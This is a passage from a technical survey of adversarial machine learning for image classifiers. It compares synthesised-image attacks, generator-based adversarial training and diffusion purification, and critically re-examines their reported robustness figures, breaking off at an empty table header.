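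$$-\log f\big(y_t \mid g(z, y_s)\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \rho,\, 0\big) - \lambda_2 \log c\big(y_s \mid g(z, y_s)\big)$$

over the code $z$, which has $m$ numbers. The first term drives the target towards the wrong label. The second keeps the code near its random starting point, within a distance $\rho$ in each coordinate. This produces variety, since otherwise every search might end at the same image. The third asks the auxiliary classifier to keep recognising the intended class. In an optional version, the attacker also adds a small pixel perturbation to the generated image.

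Another neural network can assign a picture the intended label even when the picture looks wrong to people, as *AT-GAN* (2019) points out in its account of the method. Song and colleagues therefore had five online workers label each image and took the majority vote. On real MNIST digits, this gave the correct label 99.6 percent of the time.

They first attacked two certified defences on MNIST. Each comes with a proof that, for a given share of images, no perturbation within the budget can change the label. For the stronger defence, the proof guarantees that no attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 can succeed on more than 5.8 percent of images. The workers recognised the intended digit in 88.8 percent of the synthesised images that fooled this classifier, and in 86.6 percent of those that fooled the other. Song and colleagues note that the proofs remain valid because they cover only small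 changes to existing images.

These success rates measure how often an image that fooled the classifier still showed the intended digit. They don't measure how often the search found a misclassified image, because only images that fooled the classifier were counted. The generator caused most of the failures, which were most common for the digit 1, where the success rate was 48 to 57 percent.

The results against adversarially trained networks are similar. The table compares them, in percent, with those of perturbation attacks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The task on CelebA was to classify gender.

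| Target | Perturbation attack | Synthesised images | With added perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry's network | 10.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 59.9 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| CelebA, ResNet | 20.5 | 91.1 | 86.7 |

The first column is not directly comparable with the others, because its attacks could produce any wrong label but had to stay within a budget. The difference is still large enough to show that these networks learned robustness to small changes to real images, but not to new images of the same classes.

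The weaknesses were often specific to one network. Song and colleagues tested other classifiers on the images that had fooled Mądry's network. A network with the same architecture but no adversarial training labelled 95.1 percent of them correctly, while the certified classifiers labelled 77.1 and 84.3 percent correctly.

When workers saw a synthesised digit next to a real one, they picked out the synthesised one 77 to 78 percent of the time. They picked out PGD images 88 to 93 percent of the time when the perturbation budget was large enough to fool the certified classifiers about as often as the synthesised digits did.

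### An adversarial example with nothing to remove

Purification assumes that every adversarial example has a clean original to recover, but a synthesised image has none. If the attacker's generator is good, the image already looks like a real member of its class, so a purifier that works as intended should leave it unchanged. For instance, if the image lies in the range of Defense-GAN's generator, perfect projection returns the same image with zero reconstruction error, and a detector based on that error would miss the attack.

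The 2018 attack within the range of Defense-GAN's generator exploited the same weakness, but it had to find an image close to a given test image, whereas an attacker who synthesises images can search the whole range. A purifier that changed its inputs more would lose accuracy on clean images, so the fix should again be made in the classifier.

This argument is an inference from how purifiers work. Song and colleagues attacked adversarially trained and certified classifiers, and their main experiments included no purifier. The attacker's generator would differ from the defender's, and projection is never perfect. Such imperfections made the on-range examples of 2018 ineffective until Jalal's group allowed for them. An attacker who synthesises images could also allow for them, and would have far more images to choose from.

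How much synthesized images matter depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who has to alter an existing photograph without anyone noticing gains little from synthesis, and a defence claimed to be robust only to changes below a set size has not failed when it misclassifies a new image. But someone who supplies the whole input, such as the maker of the false stop sign, has no reason to keep it close to an existing image.

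## Generators inside the training loop, and how they differ from adversarial training

A defender can use an attack generator too, by training it alternately with the classifier and discarding it afterwards.

Baluja and Fischer suggested using their attacking networks this way in 2017. They hoped that training on varied, changing perturbations would make classifiers more robust than training on existing attacks, whose results tend to look alike. Lee, Han and Lee (2017) built and tested such a system in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*.

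### How the Generative Adversarial Trainer works

For a training image $x$ with correct label $y$, let $F(x)_y$ be the probability that the classifier assigns to that label. The method begins by computing the gradient

$$\Delta = \nabla_x F(x)_y$$

which records how each pixel affects the classifier's confidence in the right answer. The generator $G$ takes this gradient as its input and outputs a perturbation $G(\Delta)$ of the same size as the image. It never receives the image itself, whereas AdvGAN's generator receives the image and no gradient.

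The generator's weights change so as to minimise

$$F\big(x + G(\Delta)\big)_y + c_g\,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2$$

The first term falls as the classifier loses confidence in the correct label. The second penalises large perturbations, and the constant $c_g$ sets the balance between the two. If $c_g$ is too small, the generator makes enormous changes, and if it is too large, the generator makes no changes. There is no hard budget on the perturbation. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the generator's last layer can output values between $-1$ and $1$, so only the penalty keeps the changes small.

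The classifier trains on clean and perturbed images in equal weight:

$$\tfrac12\, L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac12\, L\big(\theta, x + G(\Delta), y\big)$$

Each round of training has two steps:

1. Take a batch of images, compute their gradients and update the generator once.
2. Take another batch, perturb it with the updated generator and update the classifier once.

Lee and colleagues did not fully train the generator before each classifier update, because this would be slow and could overfit a limited dataset. They argued that the generator stays close to its best state as long as the classifier changes slowly. Their settings make this doubtful, because the classifier's learning rate was 0.001 and the generator's was 0.000001. They used the Adam training algorithm, in which the learning rate roughly determines how far each weight moves in one update, so the classifier's weights could move about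 a thousand times as far as the generator's.

The system resembles a GAN only in that its two networks train alternately against each other. The classifier takes the discriminator's place, but it learns to give the perturbed image the same label as the original rather than to tell real images from generated ones. The system has no discriminator to check whether the perturbed images look real.

### A learned version of FGSM

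FGSM raises the loss by moving every pixel against the gradient of the correct label's probability, so its perturbation is $-\epsilon\,\operatorname{sgn}(\Delta)$. A generator can come as close to this as desired by computing

$$G(\Delta) = -\epsilon \tanh(k\Delta)$$

for each pixel, with a large constant $k$. The function tanh rises smoothly from $-1$ to $1$, and a large $k$ turns the slope into a near-vertical step. Take a pixel with a gradient of 0.01 and a budget of 0.03. With $k = 10$ the pixel changes by only $-0.003$, but with $k = 1{,}000$ it changes by almost exactly $-0.03$. The generator of Lee and colleagues has no fixed factor $\epsilon$ after its tanh layer, but its earlier layers can learn to produce a step of the required height.

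A well-trained generator should therefore be at least as strong as FGSM, and it could be stronger because it can combine the gradients of neighbouring pixels, over a 13 by 13 area in this design, and vary the size of the perturbation from image to image. Lee and colleagues regard this variation as an advantage, because some images need only a small perturbation to fool the classifier, while for others even a large one fails. They also point out that FGSM is the best possible attack only when the classifier is linear.

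However, the generator receives one gradient per image, taken at a single point. It can only estimate how the loss behaves elsewhere in the budget, using patterns learned from other images. The gradient is also small when the classifier is confident, because the gradient of a probability shrinks in proportion to $1 - F(x)_y$ as that probability approaches 1. If the classifier labels an image with 99.9 percent confidence, the gradient given to the generator is close to zero. FGSM is unaffected because it uses only the sign of the gradient.

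### The tests of 2017

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The classifier was deliberately small, and with ordinary training it reached only about 77 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 44 percent on CIFAR-100.

Lee and colleagues first trained a generator against a fixed, undefended classifier. At small perturbation sizes, the generator lowered accuracy more than FGSM or a related one-step attack that scales the gradient to a set L2 length. This confirms that a network can use one gradient to produce a stronger attack than the standard formulas do.

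They then trained classifiers with the generator and attacked them with the L2 version of the one-step attack. These classifiers were more accurate than ones trained on FGSM examples, on clean images and across a range of perturbation sizes. The ranking was similar when the attacker used a separate, undefended network to make the images.

FGSM is a weak test of robustness because it uses only one gradient, taken at the clean image, which is the same information the generator was given during training. A network can resist FGSM and still have no robustness to PGD, as Mądry's group reported shortly afterwards. Lee's experiments included no multi-step attack, so they cannot rule out that outcome.

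The evidence is stronger for clean accuracy. The table gives averages in percent over 50 runs with different initial weights. Dropout is a common technique that switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.5 | 44.3 |
| Random perturbations | 77.6 | 44.4 |
| FGSM examples | 78.1 | 45.2 |
| One-step L2 examples | 78.0 | 45.7 |
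| Dropout | 78.5 | 46.3 |
| Generator | 80.3 | 50.4 |
| Generator and dropout | 81.6 | 50.7 |

Results vary by about half a point between runs, so the generator's gains are real for this network. Lee and colleagues report gains of 4 to 6 percent, but on CIFAR-10 the generator alone adds 2.9 points, and the gain reaches 4 only with dropout as well. They chose each method's settings by its performance on held-out images, and the settings that regularise best may not give the best protection against attacks. Training on strong attacks usually lowers accuracy on clean images, as it did for Mądry's group on CIFAR-10, so the rise here may mean that the perturbations were mild.

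### Why resisting the generator is not enough

Suppose a generator with weights $\phi$ always stays within the budget $S$. For any single image, its perturbation is one of the permitted ones, so the resulting loss cannot exceed the loss from the worst permitted perturbation:

$$L\big(\theta,\, x + G_\phi,\, y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Because this holds for every image, it also holds on average, even for the best possible choice of generator weights:

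$$\max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x + G_\phi, y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training is meant to reduce the right-hand side, while training against a generator reduces the left-hand side. The left-hand side can become small because the classifier is robust or because the generator is poor, and the training loss does not distinguish the two cases.

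A small example shows how large the gap can be. In each of two images, A and B, the attacker can change one pixel by an amount $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. The change raises the loss by $\delta$ on image A and by $\delta - 2\delta^2$ on image B. The gradient at $\delta = 0$ is 1 for both images, so a deterministic generator that receives only the gradient must perturb them identically.

| Method | Change to A | Change to B | Average rise in loss |
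|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Best generator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Exact maximum | 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

The generator does better than FGSM but reaches less than half of the true maximum. FGSM overshoots on image B and lowers the loss there by as much as it raises the loss on image A. PGD with small steps would get close to the maximum on both images, because it recomputes the gradient after each step and would detect that the loss on B starts to fall beyond 0.25.

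A generator that also receives the image could tell A from B. With unlimited capacity and perfect training, it could reach the exact maximum for every image. A real generator has to use one set of weights for the whole dataset, while PGD starts a new search for each image.

PGD training has the same theoretical weakness, since PGD also finds only a lower bound on the worst loss. But there is more evidence that PGD's bound is tight. Mądry's group restarted PGD repeatedly, and their results suggest that other gradient-based attacks would find little that PGD misses. Lee's experiments include no comparable check for the generator.

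The bound also assumes a hard limit on perturbation size, which the Generative Adversarial Trainer lacks. Some of its perturbations may exceed a given epsilon and others may be much smaller, so the classifier may not train on strong perturbations of the size a later attacker will use.

Even if a generator defeats the current classifier, the retrained classifier may still be vulnerable to other attacks, as Hu and Tan's malware detector was after every retraining.

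### Cost and variety

FGSM training, PGD training and the Generative Adversarial Trainer all leave only the classifier to deploy. They differ in how they make the perturbations.

| | FGSM training | PGD training | Generative Adversarial Trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What computes the perturbation | One gradient step | A search of several gradient steps | A network that receives one gradient |
| Limit on size | Hard budget | Hard budget | Penalty in the generator's loss |
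| Classifier gradients before each classifier update | 1 | One per step, often 7 | 1 for the perturbation and 2 to train the generator |
| Variety for a fixed image and classifier | None | Some, from random starting points | None, unless the generator changes |

An attack generator produces a perturbation in a single forward pass, but training the generator also takes time. Lee and colleagues report that their method took three to four times as long as training with FGSM, the one-step attack. FGSM training needs about two gradient computations per update, one for the attack and one for the classifier's weights. Seven-step PGD training needs about eight, or four times as many. The generator therefore saved little or no time compared with PGD in this experiment.

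Part of the computation comes from the generator's design. The classifier quickly shrinks the image to a coarser grid, but the generator works at full resolution throughout. One pass through the generator takes nearly four times as many multiplications as one pass through the classifier, counted layer by layer. With a much larger classifier, the generator's share would become small, and the method would take roughly twice as much computation as FGSM training and half as much as seven-step PGD training.

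The other common argument for generators is variety. Baytaş and Deb argue that PGD pushes images in similar directions during training and keeps ending at the edge of the budget, so the classifier overfits to that kind of attack. A deterministic generator doesn't solve this by itself because it gives the same output for the same input until its weights change, so later designs feed it random numbers.

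The average loss over many random perturbations is still only a lower bound on the exact maximum, because it is no higher than the largest loss among them, which cannot exceed that maximum. If variety helps, it must help over the course of training, by stopping the classifier from learning one narrow pattern.

### Trainers that use more gradients

*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018), by Jiang, Chen and colleagues, replaces the attacker's hand-written rule for maximising the loss with a learned optimiser, a network trained jointly with the classifier. The paper likens this joint training to a GAN. The attacker network can take the image alone or the image and its gradient as input. In one version, it is a recurrent network that imitates PGD by taking two steps, passing information from the first to the second.

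Jang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks*, used a recursive generator that takes the image, its gradient and random noise, and builds up the perturbation over repeated applications. An extra loss term encourages different perturbations for different noise. Their published code sets the number of generator iterations in training to ten. If each iteration uses a fresh gradient, the method loses most of its computational advantage over PGD.

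Baytaş and Deb collected the accuracies that several groups had reported on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The table lists these and the results for Baytaş and Deb's own method, in percent. The number after each attack is its number of steps, and a dash marks a missing result. Wang and Yu's 2019 trainer resembles Lee's but uses the image as the generator's input and keeps the perturbation within the budget.

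| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.3 | 62.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 | 45.3 | 46.5 |
| Wang and Yu | 91.1 | 72.8 | 44.3 | – | – | – |
| *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* | 85.4 | – | – | 54.3 | 52.1 | 57.1 |
| Jang and colleagues | 78.9 | 45.8 | 39.7 | – | 38.4 | 37.8 |
| Baytaş and Deb | 94.2 | 80.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 48.6 | 27.5 |

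Wang and Yu's results are what one would expect from the lower bound. Their classifier is 10 points more accurate than the PGD-trained one under FGSM but 3 points less accurate under ten-step PGD. On CIFAR-100, it leads by 9 points under FGSM, with 41.9 percent accuracy, and trails by 5 under ten-step PGD, with 18.3 percent.

*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* provides the strongest case for a learned method. The classifier trained against its learned attacker had 52.1 percent accuracy under 100-step PGD, almost 7 points more than one trained with PGD, and its accuracy barely fell between 20 and 100 steps. This is consistent with the lower bound because PGD is itself approximate, and accuracy on test images also depends on how well robustness generalizes from the training images.

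The comparison is unfair to Jang and colleagues, whose figures look poor, because their code uses ResNet-20, a small network. Baytaş and Deb used a much larger one, and larger networks tend to gain more from adversarial training. The abstract of the 2019 paper reports more robust performance against various attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, according to the code page, the group used test-set performance to decide when to stop training, which makes the reported accuracy somewhat optimistic. As a useful check that Lee's tests lacked, the code also retrains the generator against the finished classifier for 48,000 steps and then attacks the classifier with it.

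Some later work gives the learned network a smaller role. *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (2020) argues that convolutional generators are too hard to train because they have many parameters and cannot keep track of a long sequence of steps. In *LAS-AT* (2022), a "strategy network" chooses the attack strategy for each training image according to how robust the classifier currently is, instead of outputting the perturbation itself. This replaces settings that researchers would otherwise fix by hand. The network's training also accounts for how robust the classifier becomes and how well it predicts clean images. LAS-AT thus keeps the adaptability that Lee's group wanted without relying on one forward pass to find the worst perturbation.

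Most defences are designed for one type of perturbation, such as those with an L-infinity budget, and training on several types at once takes a lot of computation. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2021) uses a learned noise generator to widen the range of attacks that training covers, with the aim of improving robustness to several types. Matching PGD within a single budget would not achieve this.

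### Robustness-via-Synthesis

Baytaş and Deb removed both the image and the gradient from the generator's input and used a vector of 640 random numbers instead. The generator turns this vector into a perturbation and clips every value to the budget of 8/255. For a given vector, the perturbation is the same for every image, so the generator effectively produces a variety of universal perturbations.

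They also left out tanh because it pushed most values to exactly $-1$ or $1$, which reduced variety. The same saturation lets a generator imitate FGSM.

The generator is trained, without class labels, to maximise the optimal transport distance between the classifier's internal representations of clean and perturbed images. This distance is the smallest total squared distance between matched pairs, over all ways of matching one batch of representations to the other. The classifier then minimises its ordinary loss on the perturbed images plus the same optimal transport distance, so it learns to represent clean and perturbed images similarly.

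The resulting classifier has excellent clean accuracy and does well against short attacks, but its accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls as the attacks get longer, from 65.2 percent under 10 steps of PGD to 57.5 under 20 and 48.6 under 100. A PGD-trained classifier loses only 2 points over the same range. The decline had not levelled off at 100 steps, so a longer attack might have lowered the figure further. The Carlini-Wagner attack with 100 steps reduced accuracy to 27.5 percent, 19 points below the PGD-trained classifier.

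Baytaş and Deb say their method is comparable to the state of the art and does not reduce clean accuracy. Their CIFAR-10 results support the claim about clean accuracy much better than the claim about matching the state of the art. Their results on other datasets are more favourable. Under the 100-step Carlini-Wagner attack, the classifier kept 38.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 22.9 percent for PGD training, and 46.3 percent on SVHN, compared with 41.6 percent.

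The CIFAR-100 result is questionable. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and the classifier's clean accuracy is 18 points lower there, yet it appears 11 points more robust to the same attack. The attack may have worked less well on that network. AdvGAN images made on an undefended CIFAR-100 network also left the classifier with 52.2 percent accuracy, slightly less than the 54.5 percent left by an AdvGAN generator trained on the classifier itself, which is a mild sign of gradient masking.

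Even against attacks from another generator, AdvGAN, Baytaş and Deb's training with a generator protected classifiers less well than PGD training did. On CIFAR-10, with an AdvGAN generator trained against each finished classifier, their classifier had 72.4 percent accuracy and the PGD-trained one had 85.0 percent. PGD training also did better against AdvGAN on CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

The group's own tests suggest that the generator was not the main source of robustness on CIFAR-10. The table shows percentage accuracy under 20-step PGD after the group changed parts of the method.

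| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained without the distance penalty | 24.6 | 26.3 | 6.7 |
| Generator trained to raise the ordinary loss | 52.0 | 42.3 | 29.3 |
| Full method | 57.5 | 48.2 | 60.5 |

On CIFAR-10, adding the distance penalty to the classifier's loss raised accuracy by 33 points, while changing the generator's objective made a difference of less than 6 points. On SVHN, both changes had large effects. Varied perturbations alone gave little protection on any of the three datasets, so the classifier's loss seems to matter as much as the source of the perturbations.

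### GanDef, where the discriminator inspects the classifier

*GanDef* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2019) also combines a GAN with adversarial training, but it generates attacks with PGD rather than with a network. It adds a discriminator that takes the classifier's logits, the raw scores computed before they are turned into probabilities, and predicts whether the input was clean or perturbed.

With $z$ for the logits and $s$ for the true source of the image, clean or perturbed, the contest is

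$$\min_\theta \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[-\log D(s \mid z)\big]$$

The discriminator is trained to identify the source, and the classifier is trained to label images correctly while preventing the discriminator from identifying the source. If $\gamma$ is zero, only ordinary adversarial training remains. The classifier acts as the generator, and its output is a list of scores.

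Liu and colleagues prove, assuming networks of unlimited capacity, that at the ideal solution the logits carry no information about whether an image was perturbed. Hiding this information doesn't guarantee a correct label. Their discriminator, like APE-GAN's, would accept a perturbed 7 that passes for a clean 3, so another part of the loss has to supply the correct label.

The original version was unstable to train. The group improved stability by training the classifier to disguise the logits of perturbed images but not those of clean ones.

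The table compares GanDef on CIFAR-10, in percent, with two forms of PGD training on the same network. The budget was 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD examples only | 82.1 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| Clean and PGD examples | 83.7 | 52.2 | 43.5 |
| GanDef | 84.1 | 54.1 | 45.6 |

GanDef trains on clean and PGD examples, so the middle row is the fairest comparison. The discriminator adds about 2 points of accuracy under attack. GanDef is still less accurate under attack than training on PGD examples alone, but PGD-only training loses 2 points of clean accuracy. On MNIST, all the methods performed about equally well.

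The GanDef-Comb variant keeps the discriminator at test time as a detector. Its score under 20-step PGD rises to 73.6 percent, but clean accuracy falls to 64.0. Liu and colleagues calculate that it has the best overall accuracy once more than 41.7 percent of the inputs are adversarial. However, the attacks they tested maximise only the classifier's loss and do not try to evade the discriminator. Because the discriminator is differentiable, an adaptive attacker could add its output to the attack's objective, as Carlini and Wagner did with MagNet's detectors. The 45.6 percent for the classifier alone is therefore more trustworthy than the 73.6.

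### Generated images as extra training data

A generator can also help adversarial training by supplying new, clean-looking images, which PGD then perturbs in the same way as real ones.

More training images could help close a gap between training and test performance. Liu and Hsieh (2018), in *Rob-GAN*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD and found that it became much more robust around its training images than around test images. The sensitivity of the loss to small input changes also settled at a low level for training images but kept growing for test images as training continued. Adversarial training had made the network robust in small regions around the training images, but not in the space between them.

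Their remedy is to train on both kinds of image:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

This approach keeps the inner maximisation of adversarial training and changes only the images it is applied to. PGD still searches for the perturbation, so the lower-bound problem of attack generators does not get worse.

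Rob-GAN trains the generator and the classifier together in a modified AC-GAN, the kind of GAN that Song and colleagues used for their attacks. The classifier is the part of the discriminator that predicts an image's class. PGD perturbs each real image before the discriminator receives it. Liu and Hsieh then keep only the classifier and train it further on perturbed real and generated images.

They report that generated images raised the accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 29.6 to 36.4 percent under a strong attack. They also tested 143 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels. The table gives accuracy in percent under PGD. Pixel values here run from $-1$ to $1$, so each budget is half as large on the usual scale.

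| Budget | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 20.1 | 18.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |
| Rob-GAN | 32.4 | 25.2 | 19.1 | 13.7 |

Rob-GAN is more accurate at every budget, but its largest lead, 12 points, is on clean images. At a budget of 0.03, both classifiers keep about 42 percent of their clean accuracy. On this dataset, the generated images seem to have made the classifier more accurate overall without clearly reducing the share of its accuracy lost to perturbations. All the attacks were versions of PGD, and Liu and Hsieh only assumed that other gradient attacks would give the same results.

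They also argue that a perfectly trained GAN would reproduce the true distribution of images and so give adversarial training unlimited data. However, the generator learns only from the original training set. It can produce plausible images between the known ones, but it has no independent information about what lies beyond them, and an image that does not match its requested class trains the classifier on a wrong label.

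The case for more data does not depend on GANs. *Improving Global Adversarial Robustness Generalization With Adversarially Trained GAN* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2021) cites theoretical work by Schmidt and co-authors, which found that robust classification needs substantially more training data than ordinary classification. It also describes several studies in which extra unlabeled real images improved robustness. Those images add new information, so they are a demanding standard for generated ones.

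Wang's group describes its own generator as a form of data augmentation too, but it works differently from Rob-GAN's. It receives the perturbed image and outputs a version that should lie closer to the clean ones, and the classifier labels that output. During training, PGD attacks the generator and classifier as a single network:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(\theta,\, G(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

This exposes the generator to attacks that pass through it, which APE-GAN's training never did. The defender also cannot discard the generator after training, because the classifier has learned to label the generator's outputs. Every new image must therefore go through both networks.

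## Purification with diffusion models compared with adversarial training

APE-GAN and Defense-GAN may have been vulnerable to attack because GANs model natural images too poorly, or because purification is a weak defence with any generator. *MANI-Pure* (2025), which presents a newer purifier, cites both limited image quality and adaptive attacks as reasons GAN purifiers fell behind. Diffusion models offer a way to test whether the GANs or purification itself was the problem, because they produce better and more varied images than GANs. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, using a diffusion model to purify images before classification.

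### Adding noise, then removing it

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. Starting from pure noise, it takes away a little at a time until a new picture appears. DiffPure starts this process partway through. It mixes the incoming image $x_a$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\; x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\epsilon$$

then runs the diffusion model backwards from time $t^*$ to 0 and gives the result to the classifier. Time 0 is the image itself and time 1 is pure noise, so $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ rises. Against L-infinity attacks, Nie's group used $t^* = 0.1$ on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet.

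Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much erases the object, and the model may then fill in a different one. In the group's tests, raising $t^*$ steadily lowered clean accuracy, while robust accuracy rose at first and then fell.

The group proved that the distributions of clean and perturbed images move closer together as the noise increases. The proof doesn't establish how close they are at $t^* = 0.1$, but a rough calculation gives some idea. With the usual noise schedule, each pixel value receives noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32, on the scale from $-1$ to 1 that diffusion models use. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 is 0.063 on that scale, so in any one pixel the noise is about five times the size of the perturbation. But a perturbation that uses the full budget on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 3.5 in the direction the attacker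 chose, while the noise, whose direction is random, has a standard deviation of only about 0.32 along that direction. Most of the perturbation's pattern therefore survives the noise. The denoising network has to remove most of it, and an attacker can study that network.

A further theorem bounds the distance between the purified image $\hat x$ and the clean image $x$. With high probability,

$$\|\hat x - x\|_2 \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 + C_1\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1} + C_2\,\gamma$$

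where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants and $\gamma$ grows with $t^*$. The bound is smallest at $t^* = 0$, when DiffPure does nothing and the distance is just the length of the perturbation. It describes the damage that noise can do but doesn't show that any amount of noise brings the image closer to the original.

Defense-GAN searches for a latent code, while DiffPure starts from a noisy copy of the input. DiffPure can therefore handle photographs that a GAN could not reproduce from any code. It is also random, so two runs on the same image can produce different pictures and sometimes different labels.

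### The results of 2022

Nie's group measured robustness with AutoAttack, a set of four gradient-based and gradient-free attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, DiffPure kept 70.6 percent accuracy, compared with 65.2 percent for the best adversarially trained network that had the same architecture and used no extra data. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, DiffPure kept between 40.9 and 44.4 percent on three classifiers, 3 to 8 points more than adversarial training. None of the classifiers used with DiffPure needed retraining.

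The attack needs gradients through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate results takes more memory than a graphics card has. Nie's group used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the first and needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on how accurately the software solves the equation.

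The group also compared DiffPure with purifiers built on StyleGAN2, a much stronger GAN than the one in Defense-GAN. The task was to detect eyeglasses in CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of the CelebA face dataset. The attack combined BPDA with averaging over random draws, at a budget of 16/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Purifier | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| NVAE, a variational autoencoder | 99.4 | 0.0 |
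| StyleGAN2, search for the code | 97.8 | 10.8 |
| StyleGAN2, encoder followed by search | 99.4 | 26.4 |
| StyleGAN2, encoder only | 94.0 | 75.0 |
| DiffPure, $t^* = 0.5$ | 93.8 | 90.6 |

The three StyleGAN2 purifiers differ mainly in how they find the code, so the quality of the generator can't explain why their accuracy under attack ranges from 11 to 75 percent. The purifiers that preserved clean images best did worst under attack, perhaps because a purifier that reproduces fine detail also reproduces the perturbation. Alternatively, BPDA may be a poor attack on purifiers that change their input a lot, as it may have been on Defense-GAN. In that case, the high figures in the last two rows would be weak evidence of robustness.

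### Better gradients

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, computed gradients through a surrogate instead of using the adjoint method. A diffusion model can remove the same total noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker computes gradients through a shortened version of the defence that fits in memory, then tests the result on the full defence. The attack was PGD with 200 steps, averaging over 20 random purifications at each step. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.4 percent when the attack used adjoint gradients and 46.8 percent when it used surrogate gradients.

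They also tested GDMP, a diffusion purifier that steers each denoising step towards the input to preserve the image's content. The steering can use squared pixel error or structural similarity. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Guidance | Clean | BPDA | PGD with surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 75.2 | 38.4 |
| Squared error | 90.0 | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| Structural similarity | 93.8 | 74.0 | 6.9 |

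The three versions appear equally robust under BPDA but differ greatly under the better attack. Each gain in clean accuracy comes with a larger loss of robustness. This supports the idea that reproducing the input faithfully also preserves the perturbation, and it is evidence that a better generator would not be enough to ensure robustness.

Randomness also helped less than it first appeared to. In the 2022 tests, DiffPure had 70.6 percent robust accuracy, but a version that removed the noise without adding fresh randomness had only 39.9 percent. When Lee and Kim ran a similar comparison with their attack, the random sampler led by about 8 points at one noise level and trailed by 1 at another. Much of the original 31-point gap probably arose because a random process is hard to attack.

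Later groups computed exact gradients with checkpointing, which runs the purifier forwards and saves only the image at each step, then works backwards and recomputes one step at a time. This roughly doubles the running time but keeps graphics card memory use nearly constant. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors in earlier versions of this method. Because of rounding, some called the denoiser at slightly different diffusion times in the forward and backward passes, and all ignored gradients that pass through guidance like GDMP's.

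The missing guidance gradients mattered most for MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its designers had reported about 92 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. When Kassis and colleagues restored the gradients, accuracy fell to 25.8 percent on one of the classifiers, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. The original attack received almost no useful gradient, the same fault Athalye's group found in several defences in 2018.

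*DiffBreak* also includes a theorem stating that an adaptive attack optimises the weights of the denoising network. But those weights stay fixed during an attack. The attacker can change only the sequence of images the denoiser receives, and through them its outputs. Read this way, the theorem restates the chain rule for a combined purifier and classifier, so the case against DiffPure depends on the measurements.

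### Scoring a random defence

If a defence gives different answers on different runs, its robust accuracy depends on how those runs are scored. Suppose each purification of an attacked image independently leads to the wrong label with probability 0.1. One run will usually be right, and a majority vote of ten will almost always be right, but the chance of at least one error in ten runs is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 percent. Counting any error as a success for the attacker makes sense for a login system that allows ten attempts, but it is harsh when comparing the defence with an ordinary classifier, which gives the same answer every time.

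In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) averaged the classifier's outputs over 50 purifications. When they repeated one experiment three times on the same 60 images, the results ranged from 48 to 58 percent when they scored a single purification and from 55 to 58 percent when they scored 50.

They also warn that counting an attack as successful the first time it works can overstate its strength, because the success may depend on a lucky draw of noise. *DiffAttack* reported 46.9 percent accuracy for a DiffPure-style defence in 2023. When Du's group saved images generated with that attack and tested them again, accuracy was 61.6 percent.

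The table collects the results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, in percent.

| Evaluation | Gradients | Scoring | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
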